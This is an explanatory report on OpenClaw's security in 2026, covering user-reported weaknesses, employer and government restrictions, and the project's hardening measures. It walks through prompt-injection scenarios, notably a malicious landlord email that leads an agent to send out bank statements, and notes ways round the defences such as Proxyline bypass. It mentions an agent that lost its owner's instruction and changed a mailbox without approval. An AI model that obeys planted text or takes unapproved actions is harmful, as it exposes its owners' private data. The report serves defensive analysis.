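Nobody knew how often OpenClaw harmed its users, but people had to decide whether to run it and what to let it access. Users traded advice on Reddit, and several employers banned the program from work devices. In China, authorities restricted it in state offices, while some cities offered money to companies that built on it.

### What users reported

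In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for security concerns in Reddit forums related to OpenClaw and in the project's GitHub issue tracker, where people report bugs and request changes.

The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts published in 13 forums between January and July 2026. With comments, the collection had 175,984 entries, too many to read, so they gave two language models the same instructions for spotting security concerns and kept the 1,218 posts that both flagged. Two people independently checked each post, and a third settled disagreements. Only 162 posts described a concrete security concern about OpenClaw. On GitHub, 358 issues already carried a security label. After a manual check, 180 remained, of which 137 were closed and 43 were still open.

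The models discarded about 95% of the Reddit posts, so the result depends on how many relevant ones they missed. The researchers read 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant, but a sample of that size can't rule out that up to about 1.5% of the discarded posts were relevant. With some 24,000 posts discarded, that would be roughly 350 relevant posts, twice as many as the study found. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

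The researchers then sorted the concerns using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weakness types. One report could count several times. A Reddit post, for example, complained of an open control page, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and missing logs. In the 342 reports, the researchers counted 521 weaknesses of 59 types, which they grouped into eight categories.

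| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open control page, or an agent with more permissions than it needs |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files that the wrong people can see |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that influences what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills and add-ons that run with the agent's rights |
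| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services that are reachable from the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Repeated actions that use up paid model credits |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

The "resources" category covers harm that can occur without an attacker or access to private data. One user wrote that the agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours.

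These shares describe what people wrote about, which is not always what happened to them. Some posts passed on news. One that the researchers quote under "exposure" mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", a number that had circulated in press reports since January. The post that gave the paper its title describes what a hypothetical malicious email could do. Reddit posts averaged two weaknesses each and GitHub issues barely more than one, so Reddit supplied 63% of the total from fewer reports.

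Akhond and colleagues say they did not verify the reports. They labelled reports that contained evidence of a type of weakness, but did not test whether anyone could exploit those weaknesses. Public forums also leave out most of what happens inside companies, as well as failures that nobody noticed.

They conclude that OpenClaw's problems are recurring failures to separate what the agent should trust from what it shouldn't, rather than isolated bugs. The large "access" category is weak evidence for this because it is broad enough to include weak logins, open control pages and excessive permissions. The repeated flaws in how OpenClaw treated connections from its own machine are better evidence.

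### The advice users gave each other

The researchers also went through the 1,787 comments under the 162 Reddit posts. They found 543 practical suggestions in 315 of the comments and grouped them into seven strategies.

The most common suggestion, at 27%, was to limit the agent's access. One commenter recommended giving it a separate GitHub token that only lets it propose code changes. Another 17% of suggestions were to isolate the agent, usually by running it in a virtual machine or container, away from the owner's files. Recording and checking what the agent did made up 14%, and vetting skills 12%. "Create your own skills," one user wrote. "Don't trust anything on that store." Protecting passwords and keys, requiring a person's approval, and keeping the agent off the public internet made up about 10% each.

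Injection made up a sixth of the reported weaknesses, yet none of the seven strategies stops the model from following planted text. Most of the advice is meant to limit the damage when something eventually fools the agent, which is sensible because an owner can restrict a token but can't retrain a model. The strategies also leave out choosing a stronger model, although the project recommends it and most of the controlled tests support it.

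These percentages count suggestions from people who had chosen to join a discussion about security, so they don't measure how people in general run OpenClaw. Someone who connected a whole mailbox and had no trouble would have little reason to comment. Willison had noticed that even people who bought a separate computer for the agent were connecting it to their private email.

Akhond and colleagues infer from the repeated advice that users "often compensate for missing or weak built-in safeguards". The comments show that people thought the safeguards were inadequate, but not how many added their own. The researchers argue more persuasively that protections such as narrow permissions and approval should be on by default, because forum advice reaches only the people who read it.

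### What the advice means for one owner

Suppose again that the landlord's email contains a request for copies of the user's bank statements, and the model is likely to comply. The commenters' advice suggests four precautions, each of which would interfere with a different part of the attack.

An agent running on a separate computer can't reach bank statements saved on the owner's laptop, but if it has access to the owner's mailbox, it can still find any that the bank has emailed.

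Giving the agent a separate email account closes that gap. The owner forwards the landlord's message there, and the agent can read only what has arrived in that account. Password resets for the owner's other accounts still go to the main mailbox, so an attacker who controls the agent can't use them. Omar Shahine, a vice president at Microsoft, set up a household assistant in a similar way. According to Microsoft, it has its own Apple ID and email address, and he initially split it into three agents with different tools and security profiles. The drawbacks are that the agent can't look up the lease or last month's correspondence unless the owner forwards those too, and that the landlord gets a reply from an unfamiliar address.

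An owner who connects their main mailbox anyway can give the agent a token with fewer permissions. With read-only access, the agent can write a reply in Telegram for the owner to copy and send. By September, gogcli also offered an option that lets the agent read and send email but not modify the mailbox. The agent can then reply by itself, and this restriction would have prevented an accident like Summer Yue's. But it gives little protection against this attack, because the agent only needs to read and send email to find the statements and forward them to the landlord.

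The last precaution is to require the owner's approval before anything leaves the account. The owner sees the reply and its attachments and can refuse to send them. Akhond and colleagues found a simple version on Reddit, in which the owner tells the agent to ask before changing anything. If that instruction exists only in the chat, the model can lose it and fail to follow it, as happened with Yue's agent. Software that enforces the approval step will stop the command even if the model has lost the instruction, but this works only if the owner looks at the attachments.

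Together, these precautions make the theft of the bank statements unlikely, but they remove much of the convenience. The owner has to forward the email, wait for a draft, check it and approve it. The owner could often write a short reply to a landlord more quickly without the agent. The arrangement makes more sense for longer jobs, such as comparing 20 quotes from builders, where the agent saves hours and the owner has only one message to approve.

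### Employers' bans

On 9 February, *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported that three South Korean technology companies had told staff not to use OpenClaw at work: Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app; Naver, a search company; and Danggeun, a second-hand marketplace also known as Karrot. Kakao confirmed that it had restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". Seo had no similar statement from the other two, but BizHankook also reported a ban at Naver.

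According to Seo, the bans on OpenClaw were the first that Korean companies had formally announced on a specific AI tool since early 2025, when many organisations around the world restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek over data leaks and cybersecurity. The Korean bans came less than two weeks after the project took the name OpenClaw, so the companies were acting on the first warnings, before most of the controlled tests and before Yue's accident.

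The *Company-Wide Security Alert* from the American technology company CloudOne Digital prohibits OpenClaw on every company device and server. Employees may not connect personal devices running the agent to the company's network or internal tools, or give the agent any company data, including emails, source code, meeting notes and screenshots. Anyone who has already tried it, "even briefly", must disconnect it from all accounts and tell the security team, which will replace keys and check devices.

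Banning OpenClaw on work devices doesn't stop an employee from connecting a work mailbox to a copy at home or on a rented server. Kakao's statement, as reported, doesn't clearly cover that case. CloudOne Digital explicitly covers it, but at first relied on employees to comply and report their own use, because it promised technical controls for detecting and blocking the agent only later.

The alert also mistakenly describes OpenClaw and Moltbook as two names for one tool, a sign of how little time some security teams had to understand the software. Moltbook is a separate website where agents post. The mistake is harmless in a notice that bans both, but it could confuse someone working out which accounts to disconnect.

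Kakao later made it easier for its customers to use OpenClaw. DigitalToday's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw* describes a connection between the agent and PlayMCP, Kakao's platform for tools that AI models can use. Users can let OpenClaw work with Kakao's calendar, maps, gift shop and music service, and a chat where they message themselves. The platform also has about 200 tools from outside developers.

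To link an account, the owner agrees to share data and pastes a generated text into the OpenClaw chat. The text relies on a one-time token that expires after 10 minutes, which makes the token less useful to a thief who finds it in an old chat. The owner can disconnect the agent at any time. The token's expiry doesn't limit what a connected agent can do, so an attacker could still plant an instruction that leads the agent to misuse any tool the owner had enabled.

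Kakao's ban protected its own information from its employees' agents, while the new service let customers decide what to risk with their own data. The service therefore didn't necessarily mean that Kakao had changed its mind about the risk.

### Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft warned its staff about OpenClaw, then built a product on it within a few months. DigitalToday, citing a memo obtained by The Information, reported that a Microsoft unit working on AI safety had sent all employees a security review. The reviewers wrote that OpenClaw was not a "solved version of computer use", meaning that it did not make agents reliable at operating a computer, and warned that web-based actions could create unexpected vulnerabilities or expose information. In public guidance on 19 February, Microsoft also told organisations to keep the program off ordinary work computers.

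Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella made his best-known remark about OpenClaw at an investor conference in San Francisco, which Morgan Stanley's *Microsoft’s Nadella* dates to 4 March. According to Barry, in *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'*, Nadella described the project as innovative but said he could not release it because people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus". GeekWire later wrote that he had dismissed the technology as a security risk, but in Barry's fuller account he thought well of the idea and was talking about what Microsoft could release under its own name.

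Work on a Microsoft version had already begun. Shahine had shown his household assistant to one of the company's AI groups on 26 February, six days before Nadella spoke. By 31 March, he had a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. As of 1 May, more than 3,000 employees were using a test program called ClawPilot each day, up from 100 the previous week, according to GeekWire.

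That number may not measure how many employees were using OpenClaw itself. GeekWire calls ClawPilot "OpenClaw-based", but Microsoft describes it as a desktop agent "inspired by OpenClaw" that an engineer, Jakob Werner, had started separately. If Microsoft's description is accurate, the test shows that employees wanted this kind of assistant, but not that the company had decided the original program was safe for its computers.

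Microsoft announced the resulting product, Scout, at its developer conference in early June. Scout was at first an experimental release for organisations in an early-access programme. Administrators had to configure a device policy, and users needed a particular licence. Heath (2026) reported in *Microsoft embraces OpenClaw* that the wider release planned for later in the summer would run on OpenClaw, and that Microsoft would contribute its security controls to the open-source project.

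Scout acts under its own identity, as Shahine's assistant did. Microsoft treats the container in which the agent runs as untrusted and keeps the agent's identity, tokens and rules outside it. Every tool call, request to a model and network connection passes through a layer that Microsoft controls. The code packages come through a supply chain that Microsoft checks and signs. Reddit users recommended the same precautions, but with Scout the company's administrators manage them.

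But Microsoft dropped another part of its February advice, to give the agent no sensitive data. Scout works in email, calendars, chats and company files, so it can read both messages from outsiders and confidential documents. The remaining protection depends on how well Microsoft's controls restrict what it sends. Werner said the agent must not cancel a meeting and send its owner's personal information to everyone invited, but that the team also had to avoid restricting it "down to nothing".

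Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security company Safetica, told Barry that the reversal shows "competitive pressure will almost always win in the end". The speed of the change supports him, although his company has an interest in emphasizing the danger. But Scout differs in permissions and design from the program Microsoft warned about in February, which could hold its owner's tokens and run commands with the owner's rights, so Microsoft did not accept the same risk. Microsoft's description of Scout's controls doesn't include results from attacks on them, so it is hard to judge how much safer Scout is.

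Sopuch also objected that the more habitually people used the assistant, the more data would be at risk. According to Barry, the project's first phase was labeled "Make people addicted" in internal planning documents that 404 Media obtained. The objection is plausible for any assistant with a long memory, since each additional task gives it more data that it could leak.

### China's restrictions and subsidies

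China issued public advice about OpenClaw and gave private orders to parts of the state. In its first warning, the industry ministry drew attention to insecure installations and urged organisations to review their exposure and use strong authentication, but it did not ban OpenClaw, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*.

Three further measures became public within two days in March. On the evening of 10 March, CNCERT, China's national team for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, issued an alert. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile" and noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation. "Extremely fragile" is a fair description of the sandbox and command approval settings, but too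 harsh for the network settings of an ordinary installation. *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (Global Times, 2026) lists the accompanying advice: stronger network controls, better credential management, strict control over plugin sources, and prompt security updates.

The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a list of "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises its main points, which include using official updates, strictly limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, treats office work, software operations, personal assistance and financial trading separately, because the risks differ. ("Lobster" is OpenClaw's nickname in China.)

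For offices, the ministry recommends putting the agent on its own section of the network, away from important production systems. It also advises companies to forbid unapproved copies on internal networks, test the software before use and keep complete logs. For programmers and system operators, it recommends running the agent in a virtual machine or sandbox without administrator rights, blacklisting dangerous commands and having a person approve important operations. The document calls these measures suggestions, although some of the wording is strict.

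A separate notice for industrial companies goes further, saying that in principle they should not give OpenClaw system-level permissions, according to the text in Huanqiu. It warns that an agent could ignore an operator's instructions or issue wrong ones, stopping a production line or damaging equipment. It also warns that an agent could misunderstand an instruction and publish confidential production data. These warnings are based on the agent's design, and the available text cites no factory accident.

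The industrial notice also says that a company could expose the control page by keeping the default network settings. Like SecurityScorecard's similar claim, this was true of some container installations but not of ordinary ones. Checking the setting would do no harm, but if the page was already exposed, the advice could mislead a factory technician about the cause.

The restrictions on state bodies were less public. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Its report, reprinted as The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), relied on people who asked not to be named. They described several different rules:

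- Some organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors, for security checks and possible removal.
- Some employees could not install OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network.
- Other organisations needed only to get approval before using it.
- According to one person, a ban also covered the families of military personnel.

Some of the notices allowed use with approval, so "China bans OpenClaw" is too broad a summary. Even the narrower Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, doesn't fit those notices. The article also mentions a separate warning from China's central bank about AI in the financial sector.

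Meanwhile, local government agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups building on OpenClaw, according to The Star. Tencent, Alibaba and several AI companies were selling or promoting their own easy-to-install versions. One of them, MiniMax, had launched its agent MaxClaw in late February, and the company's shares had risen nearly 640% in two months.

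The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the notices protected the state's own computers and data, while the subsidies supported private companies that might make a profitable product. But a subsidised startup's customers would have to give its agents much the same access that worried the authorities. Bloomberg also suggested a political motive, Beijing's fear of losing control over an important technology. This interpretation may be right, but the ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

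On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published recommendations for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. Including cloud providers made sense because they hosted many of these installations and could protect every new customer, including those who never read a warning, by changing their one-click installers.

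### Advice from other governments

Other governments mostly told people how to use OpenClaw more safely. On 25 February, ThaiCERT published a warning for users that described the agent as convenient but said it had hidden risks.

On 9 March, the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC) told administrators to install the project's fixes. Its advisory, *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), lists six CVEs with a severity score of 9.3. WASOC said it had received no reports of attacks on the state government's networks. The advisory's first sentence describes a flaw that let a malicious website take over an agent without any action by the user. This appears to be ClawJacked, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.25, but the advisory lists only versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. An administrator who relied on that number could have left the agent open to the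 attack, though installing the latest version would have prevented this.

Singapore treated OpenClaw as something organisations would use. On 14 May, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Case Study* (2026) that applies the country's existing governance framework for AI agents to OpenClaw. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore highlighted the main security risks in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) and directed readers to the case study. The agency wrote that such agents "offer real productivity benefits but introduce serious cybersecurity risks".

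IMDA's case study mentions using OpenClaw to answer customers' questions on messaging platforms. This would be hard to do safely, because OpenClaw's trust model assumes one trusted person or team, while customers are strangers who write directly to the agent. A business would need to limit the agent's access to little more than public product information. The case study also mentions retrieving data from internal dashboards, and an agent that did both jobs could reveal internal figures to a customer who worded a request in the right way.

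| Date in 2026 | Issued by | Main request | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | WASOC | Install the project's fixes | Public advice |
| 10 March | CNCERT | Control networks, credentials and plugins, and install updates | Public advice |
| Reported 11 March | Chinese authorities | From prior approval to a ban, depending on the organisation | Private notices |
| 11 March | China's industry ministry | Limit permissions and exposure, isolate the agent and keep logs | Public advice |
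| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association | Recommendations for users, companies, cloud providers and developers | Public advice |
| 14 May | IMDA | Apply Singapore's framework for AI agents | Public case study |
| 28 May | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Consult the case study and consider the main risks | Public advice |

The public documents tended to add to earlier ones. For instance, the Chinese notice for factories refers to the "six dos and six don'ts", and Singapore's advisory refers to the case study. The notices to Chinese state bodies are harder to track because their texts were private and their rules differed. One organisation could have lifted its ban while another kept it, without outsiders hearing about either decision.

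## What the project changed

Much of the advice from governments and forum users asked owners to change settings themselves. Since January, the project has also added many smaller protections that every updated installation gets automatically, but the sandbox and command approval have stayed optional.

### January to March

The 30 January release, which introduced the name OpenClaw, included 34 security-related commits, according to the project. The most useful change for ordinary owners removed the option to run the Gateway without a password or token. Steinberger also announced "machine-checkable" security models that week. These are formal descriptions of how a program should behave, which other software can test against stated rules. Such checks can expose design mistakes, but the code may still not match the description.

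The project had a built-in configuration audit before it took its new name, and by 25 January its documentation told owners to run the audit regularly. The command checked for an exposed Gateway or browser control, overly broad lists of people with elevated rights, and loose file permissions. It could also make some repairs, such as limiting group chats to approved senders. Every installation includes the audit, but the owner has to run it. The project presents it as a way to check whether an installation has drifted from the defaults, so it helps more with accidental exposure than with risks in the defaults.

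OpenClaw's *Secrets Management* (2026), a page from 26 February, introduced secret references. The configuration can hold a pointer to a key stored elsewhere, such as in a password manager, instead of the key itself. OpenClaw looks up the key when it starts and keeps it in memory. Someone who copies the configuration file, or finds it on GitHub, then gets only the pointer. References were optional, and in October OpenClaw's *Secrets management* still described them as an addition to the older method. They do not protect a key if an old copy remains on the disk. The project warns that the agent can read that copy with its ordinary tools, and tells owners to remove any leftover copies before considering the change complete.

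it-huset's *Phase 3*, an unofficial setup guide, lists several other changes from these weeks that needed no action beyond updating. OpenClaw began refusing unencrypted connections to the Gateway from other machines unless the owner allowed them. It also stopped sandboxed sessions from starting helpers outside the sandbox, a fix that mattered only to people who had turned the sandbox on.

### Steinberger's move and the foundation

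When Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that his next mission was to build an agent "that even my mum can use". A few weeks earlier, the maintainer Shadow had told people who couldn't use a command line to stay away from OpenClaw. Making the program easier to install would bring in more of the people Shadow had warned away.

At first, Steinberger made every release himself. He wrote on OpenClaw's blog that by the end of April he shared the job with an employee of the new foundation. Each release now followed a script with required checks and a sign-off, and automated tests ran whole agent tasks on every proposed change. These steps make mistakes and malicious changes less likely to reach users, and users don't have to configure anything to benefit.

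In the summer, the foundation announced that it was a US non-profit with a full-time staff. OpenClaw named six engineers and four people who handled partnerships, finance, community and hiring. The project had at times received 15 security reports a day, so paid engineers may have mattered more than any single feature, although the foundation didn't say in the announcement how many of them work on security.

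Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions. OpenAI runs a team under him that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI is also a major donor to the foundation, though the University of Michigan is the largest. OpenAI has promised to support OpenClaw's independence, but the foundation's announcement includes no terms that an outsider could check.

Several companies also contributed work:

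- OpenAI provided computing for language models and Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in the code.
- NVIDIA contributed engineers' time and worked on the OpenShell sandbox.
- Microsoft and GitHub helped through GitHub's fund for securing open-source projects.
- Tencent assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub, and its security team set up a direct channel for sharing reports of flaws.

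All four have products or services connected with OpenClaw, so they have good reasons to want it fixed. They may also push the work towards companies' needs. Steinberger conceded that some of the hardening had taken features away from regular users, and that the project had accepted changes that made things worse for people running one agent on one computer.

### A smaller core and the May roadmap

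In the same post, Steinberger described moving functions out of OpenClaw's core program and into plugins, which owners install separately. Owners don't have to install the plugin for a chat service they never use, so it can't do harm on their machines. The core also depends on fewer outside code packages, which leaves attackers fewer packages to corrupt in order to reach users. Everyone gets the smaller core by default, but an owner who installs many plugins brings back much of the risk.

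The project also added better logging in standard formats that companies' monitoring systems can read. Logs can help an owner work out what the agent did, but they don't stop an attack. An owner without a monitoring system would benefit less.

*OpenClaw Details New Security Upgrades Amid Controversy* (Zhang, 2026) dates the project's security roadmap to 15 May and names Jesse Merhi as its author. In the roadmap, which is on OpenClaw's blog, Merhi is unusually frank about the limits of each measure. One measure, fs-safe, is a shared set of functions that keep file operations inside a permitted folder. It prevents a common coding mistake, but Merhi points out that it isn't a sandbox, and a plugin that can run commands can still reach other files.

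Another measure, Proxyline, sends web requests through a proxy, which the owner has to provide along with its rules. A hostile page can direct an agent to an address inside the owner's private network. OpenClaw used to check an address before fetching it, but a domain name can point to a different machine by the time the request goes out. The proxy can apply its rules at that point. Separate programs started by the agent can bypass Proxyline, and these could include gogcli, which sends the mail in the landlord example.

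The third measure targeted repeated mistakes. The maintainers had written 148 rules for a program that checks every proposed change for code patterns resembling earlier flaws. ClawJacked closely resembled a flaw the project had fixed a month earlier, so writing these rules was a sensible use of their time. The program helps all users, but only against kinds of mistakes that somebody has already found.

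### Who approves a command

In the spring, OpenClaw seems to have loosened its default for running commands. An April copy of its *Exec approvals* (2026) says that running commands without approval "is now the default host behavior". The word "now" suggests that an earlier default was stricter, which could explain why another of the project's pages still describes a default that asks for approval.

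Merhi wrote in his roadmap that approval prompts arrive faster than people can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", the project's name for running without approval. He wanted fewer prompts, ones that users would take seriously. The approval system had also begun to check commands nested inside other commands, so that a harmless outer command could not hide a destructive one.

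By the start of June, the project had introduced a compromise called auto mode, which OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes. A command on the owner's approved list runs immediately. Any other command goes to a reviewer, a language model that the owner can choose to keep separate from the agent's main one. The reviewer could originally allow a single low-risk command and passed anything doubtful to a person. If nobody was available, OpenClaw applied a fallback rule the owner had set.

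The reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the working folder and some technical details. The announcement doesn't list the owner's original request among them. In the landlord example, a command that emails a bank statement could look like an ordinary reply with an attachment, and the reviewer might have no record that the owner had asked only for an answer about the flat. According to Merhi, approval that takes account of the owner's intention is an experiment. The project hasn't published a test of how many harmful commands the reviewer stops.

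Auto mode was off by default, and the announcement said, "We are not changing the default today." In July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended it for coding agents, but on 25 November, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed unrestricted commands without prompts as the default. Auto mode had become looser because the reviewer could now allow medium-risk commands as well as low-risk ones, but unanswered approval requests were now denied unless the owner had chosen otherwise. The April page had listed a fallback that let them through.

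### Version 2.0

Version 2.0, also called v2026.8.1, came out on 30 August. By OpenClaw's count, it contained more than 16,000 merged changes, about half of the project's total, so it could have fixed many flaws and introduced many others. The project had previously made 106 releases in 230 days, but this one took almost seven weeks.

The main aim was to make OpenClaw easier to start using. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, describes a guided setup that searches the computer for AI accounts and keys the owner already has. It also refuses to create an installation open to the network without authentication, which automatically guards against a mistake that had worried researchers since January.

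The agent can now also ask for a key through a masked prompt, which keeps the key out of the chat, the transcript and the text sent to the model. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), removing a device ends its old access, and an approval applies only to the exact command the person saw. The limit on approvals helps only people who have turned approvals on.

Owners can also choose a permission level for each session, from read-only to full access. Existing sessions without a level keep their previous settings, so upgrading does not restrict them. By default, OpenClaw can now approve another machine on the owner's private network after checking its identity through SSH, a standard system for remote logins. This is more convenient, but owners who want to approve every machine by hand have to turn it off.

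| Change | Date in 2026 | Danger it reduces | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration audit | By 25 January | Accidental exposure | Included, but the owner runs it |
| Required password or token | 30 January | Strangers using the control page | On |
| Secret references | 26 February | Keys copied from configuration files | Optional |
| Smaller core | By 30 April | Corrupted outside code | On |
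| Proxyline | May | Requests to private addresses | Needs a proxy |
| Auto mode | By early June | Harmful commands | Off |
| Check on network setup | 30 August | Installations open without a login | On |
| Masked key prompts | 30 August | Keys in chats and transcripts | Used when the agent requests a key this way |

### The Register's criticism

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article from the technology news site The Register, says that the release made OpenClaw easier to use but left important protections off. The Register's three main complaints were that OpenClaw didn't encrypt stored secrets, the sandbox was off by default, and shared sessions lacked firm security boundaries. The project's documentation supports all three.

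OpenClaw confirmed in September that its secret store is "not encrypted at rest". The secrets are in a database file that other accounts on the computer can't open. That restriction does little against malware running under the owner's account, like the infostealer that copied one owner's files in February. Commands the agent runs outside a sandbox may also be able to read the file.

Encryption would mainly help if someone stole the disk or a backup. The project advises owners who want stronger storage to use an outside password manager. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* also describes a proxy for using secrets in outgoing traffic. The proxy has a list of permitted traffic and is off by default.

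ClawBeat is wrong to call the sandbox new, since Cyera had found flaws in one of OpenClaw's sandboxes in April. ClawBeat's complaint about the default is correct. On 9 September, OpenClaw still described sandboxing as off by default and said on the same page that companies need to configure stricter protection explicitly.

Shared sessions let several people work with one agent, and an administrator can decide whether each person may read, suggest changes or take part directly. Pogorelec reports that the project warns that these controls aren't a security boundary. They reduce accidental interference between colleagues but don't safely separate people who distrust each other. This is consistent with the project's trust model, although the name "multiplayer" could easily give users a different impression.

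A release soon afterwards made the problem worse for some shared installations. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) warned that agents with the relevant tools could now read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts, unless owners set limits. It told owners to review their settings before upgrading. People who had relied on the old default could lose privacy by installing an update, though updates are also how they receive security fixes.

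Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists two stable releases on 10 November. Version 2026.11.3, from the newer line, stopped some helper programs from receiving unrelated secrets and kept search keys from going to the wrong service, but added no new options. Version 2026.9.37, from the long-lived line, stopped the agent from automatically attaching photos and screenshots from paired devices to its replies. These fixes are useful, but neither set of notes mentions encrypting the secret store or turning the sandbox on by default.

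### What stricter settings take away

The default container sandbox has no network connection, and programs inside it can't change system files. An agent restricted to it couldn't have downloaded and installed transcription software for Béchard, the journalist who tried OpenClaw early on. The agent could still edit files in a folder the owner had made available, which is enough for some programming and writing jobs.

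An owner can give the sandbox network access or share more folders with it. Each exception restores a function but also brings back some of the danger. A sandbox that can reach Google and holds a token for sending mail still protects the rest of the computer, but it won't stop the agent from forwarding private messages from the mailbox.

Requiring approval for commands can interrupt jobs that run while the owner is away. If an agent that collects prices from several websites every night needs a new command while its owner is asleep, OpenClaw will normally deny the request, and the job may remain unfinished. Version 2.0 reduced this problem by letting owners give a recurring task continuing permission to run an exact command.

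That precision helps less with email. OpenClaw ties an "always allow" decision to the command's exact arguments and the folder where it ran. Each reply to the landlord normally has different text, so the owner would have to approve each one. The owner could instead add the whole mail program to the approved list, but then the agent could also send the bank statements without asking.

Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune in February that more access makes these agents both more interesting and more dangerous. That tradeoff is a good reason to let owners choose, but a weaker reason to start every new owner with unrestricted commands. People who understand the risk can loosen a strict default, but those who don't may never learn that a stricter setting exists. Auto mode seems a plausible compromise, though the project would need to publish evidence that its reviewer works before anyone could rely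 on it.

### NemoClaw and NanoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw packages OpenClaw with OpenShell and a set of restrictions. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), it applies rules for file and network access when it creates the sandbox. If the agent tries to contact a host that isn't on the approved list, OpenShell intercepts the request and the owner can decide whether to allow it. Owners of an ordinary OpenClaw installation have to add restrictions themselves.

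NemoClaw's list of approved services should make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data to an unknown server. However, the default list includes GitHub, Telegram and Anthropic's API. An attacker with an account on one of these services could try to send data there, much as PromptArmor had shown with Claude Cowork. NemoClaw's protection therefore depends partly on how narrowly it controls requests to approved services.

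The test evidence for NemoClaw is modest. In *AutoRedClaw*, attacks on stored files succeeded less often against NemoClaw than against OpenClaw, but still more than half the time. Network rules can't prevent false information from entering an agent's memory, so that result is little evidence of whether they would stop stolen data from leaving. Two of the flaws Cyera reported in April also concerned the OpenShell sandbox.

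NanoClaw is a separate, much smaller agent that runs its work in containers. In a February post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated its core at about 4,000 lines of code (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*). Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw and liked that he could understand NanoClaw's core. A small program is easier to check for flaws. In August, VentureBeat also suggested that NanoClaw might suit organisations that wanted a narrower security boundary.

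These design choices are good reasons to expect fewer coding flaws and less damage to the host computer, but neither Karpathy's post nor VentureBeat's comparison measured how often attacks succeeded.
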